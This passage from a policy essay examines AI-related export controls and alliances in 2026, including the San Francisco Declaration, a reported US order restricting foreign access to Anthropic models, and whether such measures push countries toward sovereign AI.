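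Some members went further in November with the San Francisco Declaration. Ten governments joined: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), relying on the first press report, counted nine. The ten planned five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains and technology security, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The text refers to economic coercion, non-market practices and unauthorised technology transfers but does not name China. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

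*미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026) quotes a promise to protect sensitive AI technology that would give hostile actors a considerable military or intelligence advantage if they stole it. This overlaps with safety, because a stolen frontier model is a serious danger whoever takes it. But the promise concerns who holds the technology, so it would not stop a signatory's own company from releasing a model that helped people make weapons.

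Some systems for monitoring trade could later support a safety agreement. The State Department has invited bids for one that would verify cargo cryptographically and use AI to pick out risky shipments. It would start in Panama and cost up to $50 million. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had won the contract. If the system works, it might help governments track AI chips from the factory to the data centre. Trager and colleagues want a register of chip owners for much the same purpose.

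The restriction on Anthropic's models is harder to classify because it reportedly targeted particular models for safety reasons but set access by nationality. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (The National, 2026). According to Anthropic, the department feared that someone could compromise the models and that dangerous users might get hold of them. Under the order, a Japanese hospital with excellent security would lose access while an American company with poor security kept it, and Japan could not restore the hospital's access by passing a better law.

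| Measure | What it controls | Main stated aim | Could a country gain access by making AI safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues' plan | AI products, chips and models | Public safety | Yes, though exporters could keep other restrictions |
| O'Keefe's plan | Chips, cloud computing and dangerous models | Preventing catastrophes | Yes, if it also joins in controlling exports |
| AI diffusion rule | Chips and model weights | National security | Partly, through secure data centres |
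| Agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia | Tariffs, in return for help with export controls | Economic and national security | No |
| Pax Silica | Nothing directly so far | Economic security | No |
| Order on Anthropic's models | Foreign access to two models | Keeping models out of the wrong hands | No |

### Do excluded countries build their own AI?

Critics say these measures push other countries to build their own supply. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, argues that even a short cut-off strengthens demands for "AI sovereignty", meaning national control over the technology a country uses. The EU's commissioner for the subject called the order "another wake-up call". Kerry counts some 46 countries that were publicly funding about 135 sovereign AI projects in 2026. Many of those projects must have begun before June, so the order may have increased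 support for them rather than caused them.

Chinese writers make the same argument about chips. *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势* (张, 2026), a commentary in a state newspaper, describes the San Francisco Declaration as an attempt to divide AI into camps. It cites a June Associated Press report that American export controls were helping Chinese chipmakers grow and weakening Nvidia's position in China. The newspaper has an interest in saying that the controls have failed, but a ban on foreign chips does give Chinese companies customers they would otherwise have to win from Nvidia.

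If this continues, a safety agreement would lose its leverage before anyone had used that leverage for safety, and it would have less goodwill to draw on. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for a Chinese-based internet organisation, argues that technology controls have not stopped AI from spreading and leave less room for cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the certification plan. The two positions are compatible because the report criticises controls that countries use for strategic advantage, whereas the plan would offer any country a way to gain access.

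Defenders of the controls reply that building a full supply chain is extremely difficult. Kerry accepts part of this, citing research that no country, including the United States and China, can develop AI entirely alone. A government that pays for a data centre and a national chatbot may still need foreign chips, which would remain a source of leverage. China is the main exception, since it has the money, engineers and domestic market to replace more of the chain than any other country. Delay can also be useful, because a ban that holds back a dangerous capability for a year gives developers and governments a year to prepare defences, if they use it.

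The other reply is to make dependence more attractive. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States enforce its chip controls more strictly and offer other countries useful AI applications, so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing power. O'Keefe's benefit-sharing rests on similar reasoning, and the ozone fund did something comparable by providing money for new coolants.

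Such an offer works only if countries believe it. Japan and the United Kingdom joined Pax Silica months before the Commerce Department cut off their citizens from Anthropic's models. A State Department representative defended both policies, saying that promoting American technology and protecting it were "not mutually exclusive". But a government that sees loyal partners lose access overnight has good reason to pay for an alternative, even an inferior one. A safety agreement could reduce the fear of losing access if its conditions were public and its members committed to give notice before any cut-off and to restore access once a country meets the standard again.
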